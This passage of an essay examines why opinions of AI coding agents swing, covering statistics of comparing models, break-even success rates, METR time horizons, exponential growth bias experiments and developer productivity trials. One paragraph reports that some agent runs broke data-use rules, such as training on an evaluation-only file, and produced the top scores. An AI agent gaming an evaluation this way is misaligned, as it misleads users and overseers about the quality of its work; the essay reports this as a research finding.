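where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates, and 7.85 comes from the chosen risks of error. For 50% and 60%, this gives 385 tasks on each model. At five tasks a week, that would take about a year and a half per model, by which time both would be out of date.

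Giving both models the same tasks reduces the number needed to compare them, because tasks that both solve or both fail cancel out. If the new model alone succeeded on 15% of tasks and the old one alone on 5%, about 150 tasks would be enough to detect the difference. A much larger difference, such as a rise in the success rate from 20% to 80%, would usually show up after a dozen or so tasks on each model. A user who notices that agents can suddenly do a kind of work they almost always failed at may well be right, but personal experience gives hardly any evidence that this month's model is slightly better than last month's.

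Real agents also vary widely between identical runs. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026), in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, asked agents to improve a program that predicts whether flights will leave late, and scored the results on a million flights the agents had never seen. They ran each of six combinations of agent software and model 52 times. The typical spread between runs of the same combination was larger than the gap between the highest and lowest of the six averages. Ranking the combinations reliably would have taken roughly 39 to 113 runs of each.

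They also compared a larger model with a smaller one from the same family. The larger model was clearly better on average, but if each had been run only once, the smaller one would have scored higher 28% of the time. Running a finished program again, which retrained the flight predictor, gave almost the same score, so nearly all the variation came from the agents writing better or worse programs from the same instructions.

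In that experiment, ten of the 312 runs broke the rules on how to use the data, for example by training on a file meant only for evaluation. The seven highest scores all came from those ten runs. A user who ran an agent several times and kept the best result without inspecting the code could easily have chosen one of those runs.

### When an agent starts to save time

Whether an agent is useful depends on what its failures cost as well as how often it succeeds. Take a task that needs 60 minutes by hand, and suppose that instructing the agent and checking its work takes 20 minutes. A success saves 40 minutes. A failure wastes 20, because the person still has to do the task. If the agent succeeds with probability p, the average saving in minutes is

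40p − 20(1 − p) = 60p − 20

The saving is zero when p is one third, the break-even success rate. In this setup, the break-even rate is always the time spent instructing and checking divided by the time the task takes by hand. This assumes the person does something else while the agent runs, so the agent's running time doesn't count.

The success rate an agent needs to save time depends heavily on how long its work takes to instruct, check and repair. If instructing and checking took 10 minutes, the agent would save time by succeeding on more than about 17% of tasks. If instead each failure did damage that took 30 minutes to repair, it would need to succeed on 56%. Two people whose agents both succeed on 40% of their tasks can therefore disagree about whether agents save time and both be right.

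A person can also save more time by learning which tasks to hand over. Suppose their one-hour tasks divide as GPT-5's did, and the agent succeeds half the time on the mixed third. Handing over every task saves an average of 10 minutes per task. If they instead do the third that the agent always fails themselves, the average saving across all their tasks rises to nearly 17 minutes, although the agent hasn't improved.

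How quickly a user might cross the threshold depends partly on how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR's original figures for GPT-5, which tdko quoted on the forum LessWrong, were 50% success on 137-minute tasks and 80% on 25-minute tasks. On METR's success curve, those two points give a steepness, b, of about 0.565.

The table applies that slope to the one-hour task. Each row's time horizon is four times as long as the one above, which is two doublings.

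| Agent's 50% time horizon | Success on a one-hour task | Average saving per task |
|---|---|---|
| 3.75 minutes | 9% | −14 minutes |
| 15 minutes | 24% | −5 minutes |
| 1 hour | 50% | +10 minutes |
| 4 hours | 76% | +25 minutes |
| 16 hours | 91% | +34 minutes |

Raising an agent's success rate from 10% to 90% takes about eight doublings of the horizon, but only about two of those are needed to get from 25%, where the agent wastes time, to 50%, where it saves time. At METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, the full rise would take about 28 months, and the move from wasting time to saving it about seven. Someone who tried an agent in spring and again the following winter could reasonably reverse their verdict even though capability had followed the same trend throughout.

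The slope is uncertain, partly because METR later raised its estimate of GPT-5's 50% horizon to 214 minutes on a revised set of tasks. In METR's March analysis, a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, had horizons of about 12 hours at 50% and about 70 minutes at 80%, which gives a gentler slope of about 0.41. But METR warned that a few failures on very easy tasks can make the fitted curve too shallow. When it counted every task under 15 minutes as a success, the 50% horizon fell to 9 hours and the 80% horizon rose to over 2 hours, for a slope of at least 0.64. Across these slopes, raising the success rate from 25% to 50% takes roughly 1.7 to 2.7 doublings of the horizon, so the calculation holds up reasonably well.

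A small change in how much time an agent saves can cause a large change in how much people use it. In this example, a person should do all such tasks themselves if the agent succeeds 30% of the time, but give them all to the agent if it succeeds 36% of the time, even though that saves less than two minutes per task. This could help explain how Karpathy went from using agents for 20% of his coding to 80% within weeks.

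It doesn't explain why he called the result a "net huge improvement". METR's horizon estimate rose from 3.6 hours for GPT-5 to 5.3 hours for Claude Opus 4.5, a little over half a doubling. For someone at break-even, that would raise success from 33% to about 41% and save about 5 minutes on a one-hour task. Perhaps the new models improved more on his kind of work than on METR's tasks, or he had learned to instruct and check them faster. He may also have overestimated the saving, since people judge their own productivity poorly.

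People who write about AI often say that usefulness comes in steps. Mollick's *Gradually, then Suddenly*, published on One Useful Thing, combines the jagged frontier with "capability thresholds" and describes progress as a series of sudden changes to parts of people's lives. The break-even calculation supports the idea that usefulness jumps, but it gives no reason to think that the underlying ability does too.

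### How sudden should progress feel?

METR's success curve describes software tasks with checkable results. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026), Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) tested whether other work follows the same pattern. They contrast two ways AI might advance. In a "crashing wave", success falls steeply as tasks get longer, and a better model can suddenly do a range of longer tasks that earlier models couldn't. In a "rising tide", success depends only slightly on length, and a better model does somewhat better on all tasks.

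The researchers started with the US Department of Labor's list of occupational tasks and used GPT-4 to select those where a language model might cut the time needed by at least 10%. GPT-5 then wrote realistic examples of these tasks that included all the necessary information. Forty-one models, released between June 2023 and August 2025, wrote answers of up to 700 words.

People with at least six months' experience in the occupation rated the answers from 1 to 9, where 7 or more meant a manager would accept the work without edits. The raters were not told that the answers came from AI. The July 2026 version covers 6,648 tasks and 60,845 ratings.

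Overall, 60% of the answers were good enough to use as they were, and 27% were better than an average worker's. Task length had a surprisingly small effect. For a task ten times as long, the log-odds of success (the natural logarithm of the odds) were 0.27 lower, a drop of about 6.6 percentage points from the average of 60%. When Mertens and colleagues analysed METR's data in a similar way, the drop in log-odds was 1.08, four times as large. For GPT-5 alone, the drop is about 1.9, perhaps because a curve fitted to many models at once is flatter than the curve for any one of them.

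For a user, the important difference is how fast success rates rise. The next table combines each slope with its doubling time, using GPT-5's slope and the November 2026 doubling time for METR's tasks.

| | METR's software tasks | MIT's written tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in log-odds per doubling of the horizon | 0.565 | 0.081 |
| Doubling time of the horizon | 3.6 months | 2.7 months |
| Time for success to rise from 25% to 50% | about 7 months | about 3 years |
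| Rise in success per year, when near 50% | about 47 points | about 9 points |

The horizon doubles faster on the MIT tasks, even though the success rate rises only about a fifth as fast. This happens because raising a nearly flat curve slightly moves the point where it crosses 50% far to the right. Mertens and colleagues therefore prefer to measure progress by the success rate. On tasks of about an hour and a half, the leading models' success rate rose from roughly 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to above 70% in the third quarter of 2025.

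If someone's work followed the MIT slope, they should see steady, modest improvement and few surprises. On METR's slope, an agent could go from wasting their time to saving it between two trials in the same year. METR's tasks are closer to what coding agents do. They require a working program, and one error can ruin hours of otherwise good code, whereas a report with one weak paragraph is often still acceptable.

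Occupation doesn't explain the difference. In the MIT study, the slope for computing and mathematical jobs was −0.29, close to the average. Tasks for those jobs, like the rest, called for a short written answer to a self-contained question. The models had no files to open or programs to run, so the study didn't test coding agents.

Mertens and colleagues checked several other explanations for why their slope is flatter than METR's. Removing the shortest tasks from METR's data barely changed its slope. Estimates of how long tasks take would typically have to be off by a factor of 5.5 to make a METR-like slope look as flat as theirs.

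They also doubt that noise in the ratings matters much, but their case for this is weaker. Random mistakes in a yes-or-no verdict push every success rate towards 50%, which flattens the curve. If raters gave the wrong verdict a fifth of the time, true rates of 90% and 10% would appear as 74% and 26%. Nobody knows how often the raters were wrong, so the true slope could be somewhat steeper than the published one.

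A flat curve also doesn't show that each task improves gradually. Suppose each task went from certain failure to certain success at one model release, and which release it was had little to do with the task's length. Average success would still rise smoothly and depend only slightly on length, as the MIT study found. People with varied work should therefore notice gradual improvement, while those who do one kind of task, or judge AI by one favourite test question, may see no progress for a year and then complete success.

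### When the service really does get worse

Sometimes the user is right that an agent has got worse. In August 2025, people began to complain about Claude's answers. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, the cause was three overlapping bugs. One sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers meant for much longer conversations. The share was 0.8% at first, but after a routine change to how Anthropic distributed traffic, it reached 16% in the worst hour on 31 August.

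About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message sent to the wrong servers. Later messages in the same conversation were likely to go to those servers too, so one programmer could get poor answers all afternoon while a colleague using the same model noticed nothing. Another bug occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers and obvious syntax errors into code.

Similar complaints about Claude Code followed in the spring of 2026. This time the causes were in the software around the model and its settings, as Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* explains.

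| Change to Claude Code | Dates in 2026 | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Lower default setting for how long the model reasons | 4 March to 7 April | Faster answers that users found less intelligent |
| A bug that kept deleting earlier reasoning after an idle hour | 26 March to 10 April | Forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tool |
| An instruction to write more briefly | 16 to 20 April | Worse code, with a 3% drop on one evaluation |

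Willison (2026) concluded that two months of complaints had been "grounded in real problems". In both episodes, however, Anthropic had found the early reports hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback, and its own tests had initially failed to reproduce the problems. In the spring, two unrelated experiments made the deleted-reasoning bug harder to reproduce, and Anthropic's engineers took more than a week to find the cause.

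Users' one advantage over the tests was that some symptoms were distinctive. A single Thai word in the middle of an English answer is good evidence of a fault. But nobody could have detected the effect of the brevity instruction by counting their own successes. If the instruction lowered a success rate from 50% to 47%, a user would need more than 4,000 tasks with it and as many without it to confirm the drop.

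Users can also complain that an agent has got worse when it hasn't changed. Suppose 100,000 people each give an agent five unrelated tasks in a week, and it succeeds half the time. About 3,100 of them will see it fail all five. Many will remember better weeks and sincerely report a decline.

OpenAI's Codex team looked into complaints of this kind in October 2025. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that the team found smaller faults, but no single large one that would explain a steady decline. Some older hardware performed slightly worse, and a bug that could make the model switch languages mid-sentence had affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions.

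Part of the explanation was how people were using Codex. When a conversation grows too long for the model to read at once, the software replaces it with a summary and continues from there. More sessions were getting long enough to be summarized, and the team's tests confirmed that performance fell with each summary. Users were also connecting more outside tools. Somebody who tried more ambitious work could therefore get worse results from the same model.

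All of these accounts come from the companies that sell the agents. Anthropic says that it never reduces a model's quality because of demand, the time of day or the load on its servers, but outsiders can't inspect the servers to check. They can only compare the agent's results over time, so small samples are a problem here too.

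## How well do people judge exponential growth?

People who try a new agent compare it with what they expected, and people tend to underestimate where an exponentially growing quantity will be later. Psychologists have known about this tendency, called exponential growth bias, since the 1970s. Kucharski's example in *Exponentially counterintuitive* is a drop of water in Wembley Stadium that doubles in size every minute. The water fills the stadium in 46 minutes, but after 40 minutes it takes up less than 2% of the space.

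The bias could explain why new agents surprise people. It has more trouble explaining why the same people are later disappointed.

### Continuing a series of numbers

In 1975, Wagenaar and Sagaria published what seems to be the first experiment on the bias. They showed people five yearly values of a growing quantity, such as 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148, and asked them to continue the series by intuition. Each number is about 2.7 times the one before, so after another five years the series reaches 22,026.

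Timmers and Wagenaar (1977), in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, summarise the answers with a simple formula. If a series really multiplies by e^b each year, people predict as though it multiplied by

α × e^(βb)

β is the share of the growth exponent that a person takes into account, and α reflects their willingness to give large numbers. Someone who judged growth perfectly would score 1 on both. For most people, β was about 0.20 when they saw a table of numbers and only 0.04 with a graph.

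In the example series, b is 1. With α at 1, a person who saw the table would predict about 400, and a person who saw the graph about 180. α varied a good deal between people, and an α of 1.1 would raise the prediction from the table to about 650. A straight line through the last two numbers, which differ by 93, would reach 613 after five more steps, so people did roughly as badly as if they had extended that line.

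When asked to predict each year in turn, people applied the same multiplier at every step, but it was too small. Their predictions were therefore exponential rather than linear, but grew too slowly.

Seeing more data made people's predictions worse. In *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data*, Wagenaar and Timmers (1978) showed 128 psychology students the same stretch of growth as three, five or seven numbers. Students who saw three numbers gave answers about three times as high as those who saw seven. For the series from 3 to 148, the fitted predictions with three, five and seven numbers were about 780, 440 and 320 respectively, and the right answer was about 8,100. Wagenaar and Timmers had expected this because they thought people judge growth from the gaps between neighbouring numbers, which shrink as more numbers fill the same stretch. But β was close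 to zero in all three groups, so seeing fewer numbers only gave students a general feeling that the answer would be large.

People don't have this trouble with straight-line trends. In *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*, Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022) tested 521 people and found that they extended such trends precisely and with little bias.

### Loans, savings and confidence

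Stango and Zinman (2009), in *Exponential Growth Bias and Household Finance*, looked for the bias outside the laboratory, using American household surveys from 1977 and 1983. Respondents estimated how much they would repay in total on a $1,000 purchase over 12 monthly instalments, and then what interest rate that implied. Someone who answered $1,200 might give the rate as 20%. The true annual rate is about 35%, because each instalment reduces the debt, so the borrower owes the full $1,000 for only the first month.

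Households that made larger errors borrowed more and saved less, even after Stango and Zinman allowed for many other differences between households. This is a correlation, and answering the question also requires understanding instalments. There is some evidence that the misjudgement itself costs people money. *Exponential-Growth Bias and Overconfidence* (Levy and Tasoff, 2017) cites a later study by Stango and Zinman of a law that made lenders disclose the annual rate. Before the law, people with larger errors paid higher rates on personal loans than others, and disclosure narrowed the gap.

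Levy and Tasoff wanted to know why people who misjudge exponential growth don't get help. They gave 96 students 32 questions about growing investments, without calculators or a time limit. Each student was paid for one randomly chosen question, earning $25 for a perfect answer and less for a worse one. Before giving their final answers, the students stated how much they would pay to be told the correct one.

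Without help, students would have earned $11.33 on an average question. The correct answer was worth another $13.67 to them, but they offered $5.70 for it. Overall, 86% of them were overconfident in their answers, and those with the strongest exponential-growth bias tended to be the most overconfident. The students also offered an average of $4.59 for the use of a spreadsheet, which did not significantly raise the earnings of those who received one. Cordes, Foltice and Langer (2019), in *Misperception of Exponential Growth*, likewise found that people paid for accuracy strongly overestimated how accurate they had been.

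Levy and Tasoff's result suggests that the people who most need financial advice want it least, but Stango and Zinman found that more-biased households used more of it. Perhaps people in debt seek advice whether or not they understand how they got into debt.

### Wording that helps

Schrittwieser compared attitudes to AI with the first weeks of Covid-19, and experiments from that time tested how people judged the growth in cases. *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (Lammers, Crusius and Gast, 2020) reports three online experiments with Americans in the second half of March 2020. In the first, participants guessed the number of US cases on each of the previous five days. Their average guesses rose almost in a straight line, were too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, and understated the growth over the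 period by 45.7%.

In the second experiment, half the participants first read a three-sentence explanation that many people wrongly imagine cases rising at a steady pace, and that US cases were doubling every three days. This partly corrected the shape of their guesses and made them somewhat more supportive of social distancing.

In the third experiment, all participants learned the current number of cases and that it doubled every three days, and then predicted the number 15 days later. Half of them first predicted the numbers for days 3, 6, 9 and 12. Their final predictions were 173% higher, or about 2.7 times those of the group that predicted only day 15.

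Wagenaar and Sagaria (1975) had found no benefit from going step by step. Lammers and colleagues suggest that their participants were more willing to learn because the virus threatened them personally. A simpler explanation is that the 1975 participants had to work out the growth rate from the series, got it wrong and repeated the mistake at each step. The American participants in the Lammers study already knew the doubling time, and each step was exactly one doubling.

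*How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases* (Schonger and Sele, 2020) tested how wording affects estimates of exponential growth, using 459 Swiss university students from non-technical subjects. The students read about a country with 974 cases of a disease. Some read that cases grow by 26% a day, and others read that they double every three days, which is the same rate. Some then estimated the number of cases after 30 days, and others estimated how long it would take to reach a million.

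| | "Grows by 26% a day" | "Doubles every 3 days" | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median estimate of cases after 30 days | 15,000 | 256,000 | about 1 million |
| Share who underestimated growth | 90% | 67% | |
| Median estimate of days to 1 million cases | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Share who underestimated growth | 42% | 21% | |

Giving students a doubling time improved the median guess seventeenfold, and asking when the outbreak would reach a given number of cases, instead of how many cases there would be, removed the median error altogether. The median estimates were also close in a slower outbreak that doubled every eight days, at 90 and 80 days to reach a million cases, when the correct answer was 80. *Intuition and exponential growth* also notes that the bias was weaker in the slower outbreak, where 65% of the students who read a growth rate underestimated the number of cases, compared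 with 90% in the faster one.

Turning a growing quantity into a shrinking one helps too. In Timmers and Wagenaar's experiment, 35 students extended series of falling numbers. This is like describing population growth as a fall in square miles per person. The typical student took more than half of the exponent into account, and the best quarter were about right.

Writers on AI already tend to use the more helpful format, since METR reports doubling times instead of monthly growth rates. The "when?" question is also easy to ask about AI. For example, going from tasks that take people a working week to tasks that take them a working month requires about two doublings, which would take a little over seven months on METR's latest trend.

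These techniques can't be used to predict whether the growth will continue. Lammers and colleagues put the number of US cases at about 200,000 at the end of March 2020. If that number had kept doubling every three days, it would have passed 200 million by the end of April, well over half the population. Growth that looks exponential usually slows down, so a low guess can be sensible in real life. That doesn't justify the laboratory errors, because Wagenaar and Timmers told people to assume nothing would interfere with the growth.

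### Charts

Since people extend straight lines well, logarithmic charts ought to help them. In *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth* (2021), Hutzler, Richlan and colleagues gave 122 volunteers a short briefing on logarithmic scales, then showed them the first 20 days of several imaginary epidemics and asked them to predict the number of cases on day 30. When growth averaged 31% a day, predictions from logarithmic charts were close to correct, while those from linear charts were too low.

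For faster epidemics, people made the largest errors with linear charts whose vertical axis ran to 10,000, as it might if a country with a worse outbreak shared the chart. When the axis stopped at 1,000, they did about as well with linear charts as with logarithmic ones. So a good part of the error came from the tall axis, which made the early growth look flat.

A linear chart of time horizons has the same problem. On a chart 20 centimetres high with Claude Opus 4.6's 12 hours at the top, GPT-4's 3.5 minutes would be about a millimetre from the bottom. Years of steady doubling would look like a flat line followed by a sudden steep rise.

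Logarithmic charts confuse many readers in a different way. In *Is my visualization better than yours?*, Melnik-Leroy, Aidokas and colleagues (2023) showed Lithuanian students the same invented Covid-19 data on either a linear or a logarithmic scale. Students who saw the logarithmic chart made more mistakes in reading it, for example about how many cases there had been on a given day, but fewer mistakes in predicting what would come next.

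Readers make these errors when they assume that equal distances on the axis represent equal differences in value. On a logarithmic chart of time horizons, a point halfway between the lines for 1 hour and 10 hours means about 3.2 hours, but a reader making this assumption would say 5.5. Scientific training doesn't prevent the errors. Melnik-Leroy and colleagues cite a study in which professional ecologists also read graphs more accurately with linear axes. In their own experiment, computer science students initially did no better than language students. A short lesson reduced errors on both kinds of chart, and the computer science students learned more from it.

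The same paper cites a study in which logarithmic charts also made predictions worse. Hutzler's volunteers had been briefed, but the people in that study may not have been, so for a general audience it is probably safest to explain the scale or show both charts.

### Six doublings

Suppose an agent's time horizon has just risen from half an hour to one hour and keeps doubling. One person forecasts once, today, and expects the horizon to grow by half an hour in each doubling period. Another updates the forecast after each doubling and expects the next increase to equal the latest one.

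| Doublings from now | True horizon | Guess made today | Guess made one doubling earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 hours | 1.5 hours | 1.5 hours |
| 2 | 4 hours | 2 hours | 3 hours |
| 3 | 8 hours | 2.5 hours | 6 hours |
| 4 | 16 hours | 3 hours | 12 hours |
| 5 | 32 hours | 3.5 hours | 24 hours |
| 6 | 64 hours | 4 hours | 48 hours |

At METR's latest doubling time, six doublings take just under 22 months. By then, the guess made today will be too low by a factor of 16, whereas a person who keeps checking always guesses 25% too low.

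These errors feel very different to someone using the agent. Suppose both people try tasks of the length at which they expect it to succeed half the time. On the success curve METR fitted to GPT-5, the person who checks at every doubling would see it succeed 56% of the time, which is too close to 50% for anyone to notice in a few weeks of their own work. The person who stayed away for 22 months would try four-hour tasks and see the agent succeed on about 91% of them.

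So the bias predicts that people who come back to AI after a long break will be astonished, while people who use it every day will hardly be surprised. It may well have affected the programmers who first tried the new models over the Christmas break of 2025. It explains much less of Karpathy's change of mind, because he was using agents daily at the time.

### From underestimation to swings

In every row of the table, the agent turns out better than either person expected. Someone whose only error was exponential growth bias would underestimate agents every time, so they would be repeatedly impressed and never disappointed. The bias alone therefore can't make people alternate between awe and contempt.

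It is also unclear how far these experiments apply to people who use agents, since none of them asked about AI. Participants saw a series of numbers or knew the growth rate, whereas a user has to infer any trend from watching an agent fix one bug and botch another. Researchers could easily test how well people predict AI progress by showing them the leading time horizons up to 2024, asking them to predict the figure for 2026, and comparing a group that sees a doubling time with one that doesn't.

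Users most directly experience how often an agent succeeds, and that rate has to level off because it cannot exceed 100%. For the one-hour task used earlier to illustrate break-even, success rose from 9% to 24%, 50%, 76% and 91%, at intervals of about seven months. Suppose a person expects each rise to equal the last one. After seeing 9% and 24%, they expect 39% and are pleasantly surprised by 50%. They then expect 76% and get it. Next they expect complete reliability, but the agent still fails one task in eleven.

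The same habit of extrapolating in a straight line first pleasantly surprised the person and then disappointed them, although the agent improved throughout. But that is only one change of mood in more than two years, and it assumes that the person can measure success rates accurately. Opinions that swing within weeks must have another cause. One is small samples of an agent's work, which can produce such swings without any psychological bias.

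One psychological explanation for faster swings would be that people expect too little, so a new model beats their expectations. They would soon take its abilities for granted, and then expect so much that ordinary failures look like proof that it is all hype.

The best-supported claim is that people underestimate exponential growth, at least in number series, loans and epidemics. The title of Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* suggests that specialists can also expect too little of AI. If people expect too little, it mostly follows that a new model will surprise them. The surprise may be greater when the model also crosses the break-even point. Karpathy's and Willison's accounts of late 2025 fit this description, but they are two people's recollections.

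Overconfidence could make the surprise even stronger. Levy and Tasoff calculated that the low prices students offered for correct answers made sense only if the students believed the variance of their errors was a quarter of its real size. Someone that sure of a low expectation may conclude that AI has suddenly leapt ahead, when in fact their expectation was too low. The study asked about investments, so applying it to AI is an inference.

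The next step, quick habituation (the weakening of a response to something that keeps happening), is also an inference. None of the growth experiments followed people's reactions over time, though it is plausible that an agent which writes a working program in ten minutes would seem miraculous in the first week and slow in the fourth. The nearest evidence is research on Israelis who had lived through very high inflation in the early 1980s, which found that they underestimated exponential growth less than other people did. If people adapt to AI in the same way, experience should make their expectations more accurate, and progress should surprise them less.

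The claim that people expect too much after a surprise is the weakest part of the argument, because it conflicts with the laboratory results. Participants who saw a steeply rising series still predicted too little growth, so it would be odd if one impressive new model made the same people predict too much.

Most likely, people overestimate what an agent can do now but underestimate how fast it will improve. The first mistake is easy to make because agents are better at some tasks than others. Someone who has just watched an agent rewrite a module in an afternoon may trust it with a simple change to a settings file, and feel cheated when it breaks the build. If so, people's contempt for agents comes from assuming that success at one task predicts success at another, and exponential growth bias contributes only to their awe.

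Written predictions could separate the two mistakes. Users could write down how often they expect the next model to succeed on a fixed set of tasks, and how often they expect the current model to succeed on a kind of task they haven't yet given it. If this account is right, predictions about the next model should usually be too low, and predictions about the current model made just after a success should often be too high. Kucharski also recommends writing down forecasts of exponential growth, because people who failed to imagine the growth tend not to remember that they failed.

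## Can people tell how much an agent helps them?

Uplift is the change in a person's speed or output caused by using AI. Programmers who use an agent know how long the work took, but to judge their own uplift they have to guess how long it would have taken without the agent. Since early 2025, METR has run two randomised trials, a survey and a pilot experiment to find out how much AI helps. The first trial also tested whether participants could tell how much it helped them.

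### The early-2025 trial

For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 programmers who worked on large open-source projects. On average, the programmers had worked on their projects for five years, and the projects had 1.1 million lines of code. METR paid them $150 an hour to fix bugs and add features from their own lists of work. The tasks took about two hours each.

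Before each task, the programmer forecast how long it would take with AI and without it. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI. If they could, they could choose any tool or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models at the time. Because the programmers defined each task before the coin flip, they couldn't look more productive by writing longer code or splitting one task into several.

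The developers completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, but the developers had forecast that AI would cut the time by 24%, and after the study they still believed it had cut it by 20%. METR also offered 34 economists and 54 machine-learning experts money for accurate predictions. The economists expected AI to cut the time by 39%, and the machine-learning experts expected 38%.

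The 19% slowdown comes from a fairly simple model, which Recht (2025) sets out and criticises in *Are Developers Finally Out of a Job*. The model uses the programmer's own forecast to measure how hard a task is. It multiplies that forecast by one constant for tasks without AI or another for tasks with AI, then by a random factor for everything else. The constant with AI was 19% larger. Without the adjustment for difficulty, the slowdown would have been 34%, because random assignment happened to put slightly harder tasks in the AI group.

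Recht objects that a clean comparison requires independent tasks, and one programmer's tasks aren't independent. For example, something a programmer learns on one task might speed up the next. This matters because METR (2026) gives a confidence interval of 2% to 39%, which only just excludes zero, and a method that allowed for more dependence could well produce a wider interval.

METR (2025) considered reporting only the gap between what the programmers expected and what happened, without emphasising that AI had slowed them down. The gap is a more reliable finding than the slowdown, because even if AI had made the tasks take only 2% longer, people who believed it had saved them 20% would have been wrong by 22 percentage points.

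### Why they were slower and didn't notice

The programmers could have ignored AI whenever it didn't help. If they had wanted only to finish quickly, and had judged correctly when AI would help, access to it couldn't have slowed them down on average. Their overoptimism therefore helps explain the slowdown. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes and found evidence for five, including overoptimism, evidence against six, and unclear evidence on ten.

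The other four likely causes concern the work. The programmers knew their projects so well that AI could add little, and it slowed them down more on the kinds of task they knew best. The projects were large and complex. Much of what a contributor needed to know about them was undocumented, such as which odd line of code had to stay to keep older software working. The AI was also unreliable. The programmers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions, and 56% of them said they often had to make major changes to its code. One spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI, then undid all the changes and started again by hand.

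Screen recordings show that when AI was allowed, the programmers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up. They spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output and about 4% waiting for it. They also wrote prompts and were idle somewhat more often.

The programmers may have mistaken less effort for less time. One said that a task with AI "felt like less effort", and 69% of the group kept using Cursor after the study. But another noticed no difference in effort, and Becker and colleagues class this explanation as unclear. Knowingly accepting slower work because it is more pleasant isn't a mistake, but these programmers believed they were faster.

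The developers were fairly good at judging time in general. Their forecasts of how long a task would take had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual time, both with AI and without. The 19% slowdown is based mainly on times they reported for each task, and other ways of measuring the outcome gave similar results. Even after reporting those times, they believed AI had sped them up.

Their opinions didn't swing, either. After dozens of hours of work, their estimate of AI's effect had moved by four percentage points, when it should have moved by more than 40. Misjudging uplift therefore doesn't make opinions swing by itself. But when people can't tell whether they are above or below the break-even success rate, using the agent does little to correct their opinions, which might otherwise steady them.

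The slowdown occurred when experts used AI tools from February to June 2025 on large projects they knew well, so it isn't evidence that today's agents slow people down. Even then, it didn't apply to all programming. Becker and colleagues cite an experiment in which programmers with a weaker AI wrote a simple web server 56% faster, though the task was small, self-contained and of a kind that models had probably seen many times in training.

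### The late-2025 trial

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, including agents such as Claude Code and Codex. Ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 projects, some smaller and newer than those in the first trial. The design was the same, but the pay was $50 an hour.

| Group | Programmers | Change in time when AI was allowed | Confidence interval |
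|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, returning | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025, new | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both late-2025 intervals include zero, so neither result alone shows that AI saved time. The change since the first trial is a little clearer. If we treat the two trials as independent, the published intervals imply that chance alone would produce a difference as large as the one between +19% and −18% about one time in 40. But six of the original programmers didn't return, and their absence could account for part of the difference.

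METR doesn't trust these numbers much (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026, *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*). More programmers were declining to join the study because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI, and the lower pay probably made this worse. The trial therefore missed many of the people who expected the most from AI.

The trial was also missing many of the tasks on which participants expected AI to help most. Between 30% and 50% of them told METR that they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 by hand. Suppose this programmer had one such task and ten two-hour tasks on which AI made no difference. All the work together would take 40 hours by hand and 22 with AI, a saving of 45%. If the programmer submitted only the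 ten short tasks, the trial would show no saving.

Some participants also left submitted tasks unfinished when the coin flip ruled out AI, and one finished none of these. If people tend to abandon the longest tasks, the ones they complete will make working without AI seem faster than it is. Agents also made time harder to measure, because programmers often worked on a second task while an agent handled the first, and it was then unclear how many hours to record for each.

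METR concluded that its results were probably a lower bound on the true speed-up, and that programmers were probably gaining more from AI in early 2026 than a year before. That seems likely, but the conclusion relies partly on the kind of judgement that programmers got wrong in the first trial. Nobody timed how long the 20-hour task took without AI. And when programmers withhold tasks, the measured speed-up is too small only if they can tell which tasks AI helps with most, though they may still overestimate how much it helps.

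### Faster is not the same as more valuable

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and company founders. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. METR also asked three questions about how much more valuable their work had become, such as how many copies of themselves without AI their team would need to replace them. The median answers were between 1.4 and 2 times.

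The difference arises because people change what they do when AI makes some tasks much faster. METR gives the example of an academic who spends four hours of a 40-hour week using AI to build a small website that would have taken 120 hours by hand. The academic spends the other 36 hours on ordinary work at the usual speed. Without AI, the week's work would have taken 156 hours, so the academic can truthfully report working 3.9 times as fast. But the website may be worth very little, and without AI the academic would never have spent three weeks building it.

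METR (2026) distinguishes three measures of uplift. Uplift on old tasks compares how long the work people did before AI takes with and without it. Uplift on new tasks makes the same comparison for the work they choose to do now that they have AI. Uplift in value is how much more their work is worth with AI, and under some simplifying assumptions it lies between the other two.

Suppose an engineer spends an eight-hour day writing four documents and four pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code), at an hour each. AI then halves the time each pull request takes. The engineer still spends half the day on each kind of work, but now produces four documents and eight pull requests. With AI, the old workload would take six hours instead of eight, an uplift of 33%. The new workload takes eight hours with AI and would have taken 12 without it, an uplift of 50%.

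The increase in the day's value depends on how useful the extra pull requests are. In METR's illustration, value is the square root of the product of documents and pull requests, so each extra pull request adds less than the one before unless the number of documents also rises. The day's value then rises by 41%, from 4 to about 5.7. The table also shows a more extreme case, in which AI cuts the time for a pull request from five hours to one.

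| Measure of uplift | Pull requests twice as fast | Pull requests five times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| On old tasks | +33% | +67% |
| In value | +41% | +124% |
| On new tasks | +50% | +200% |

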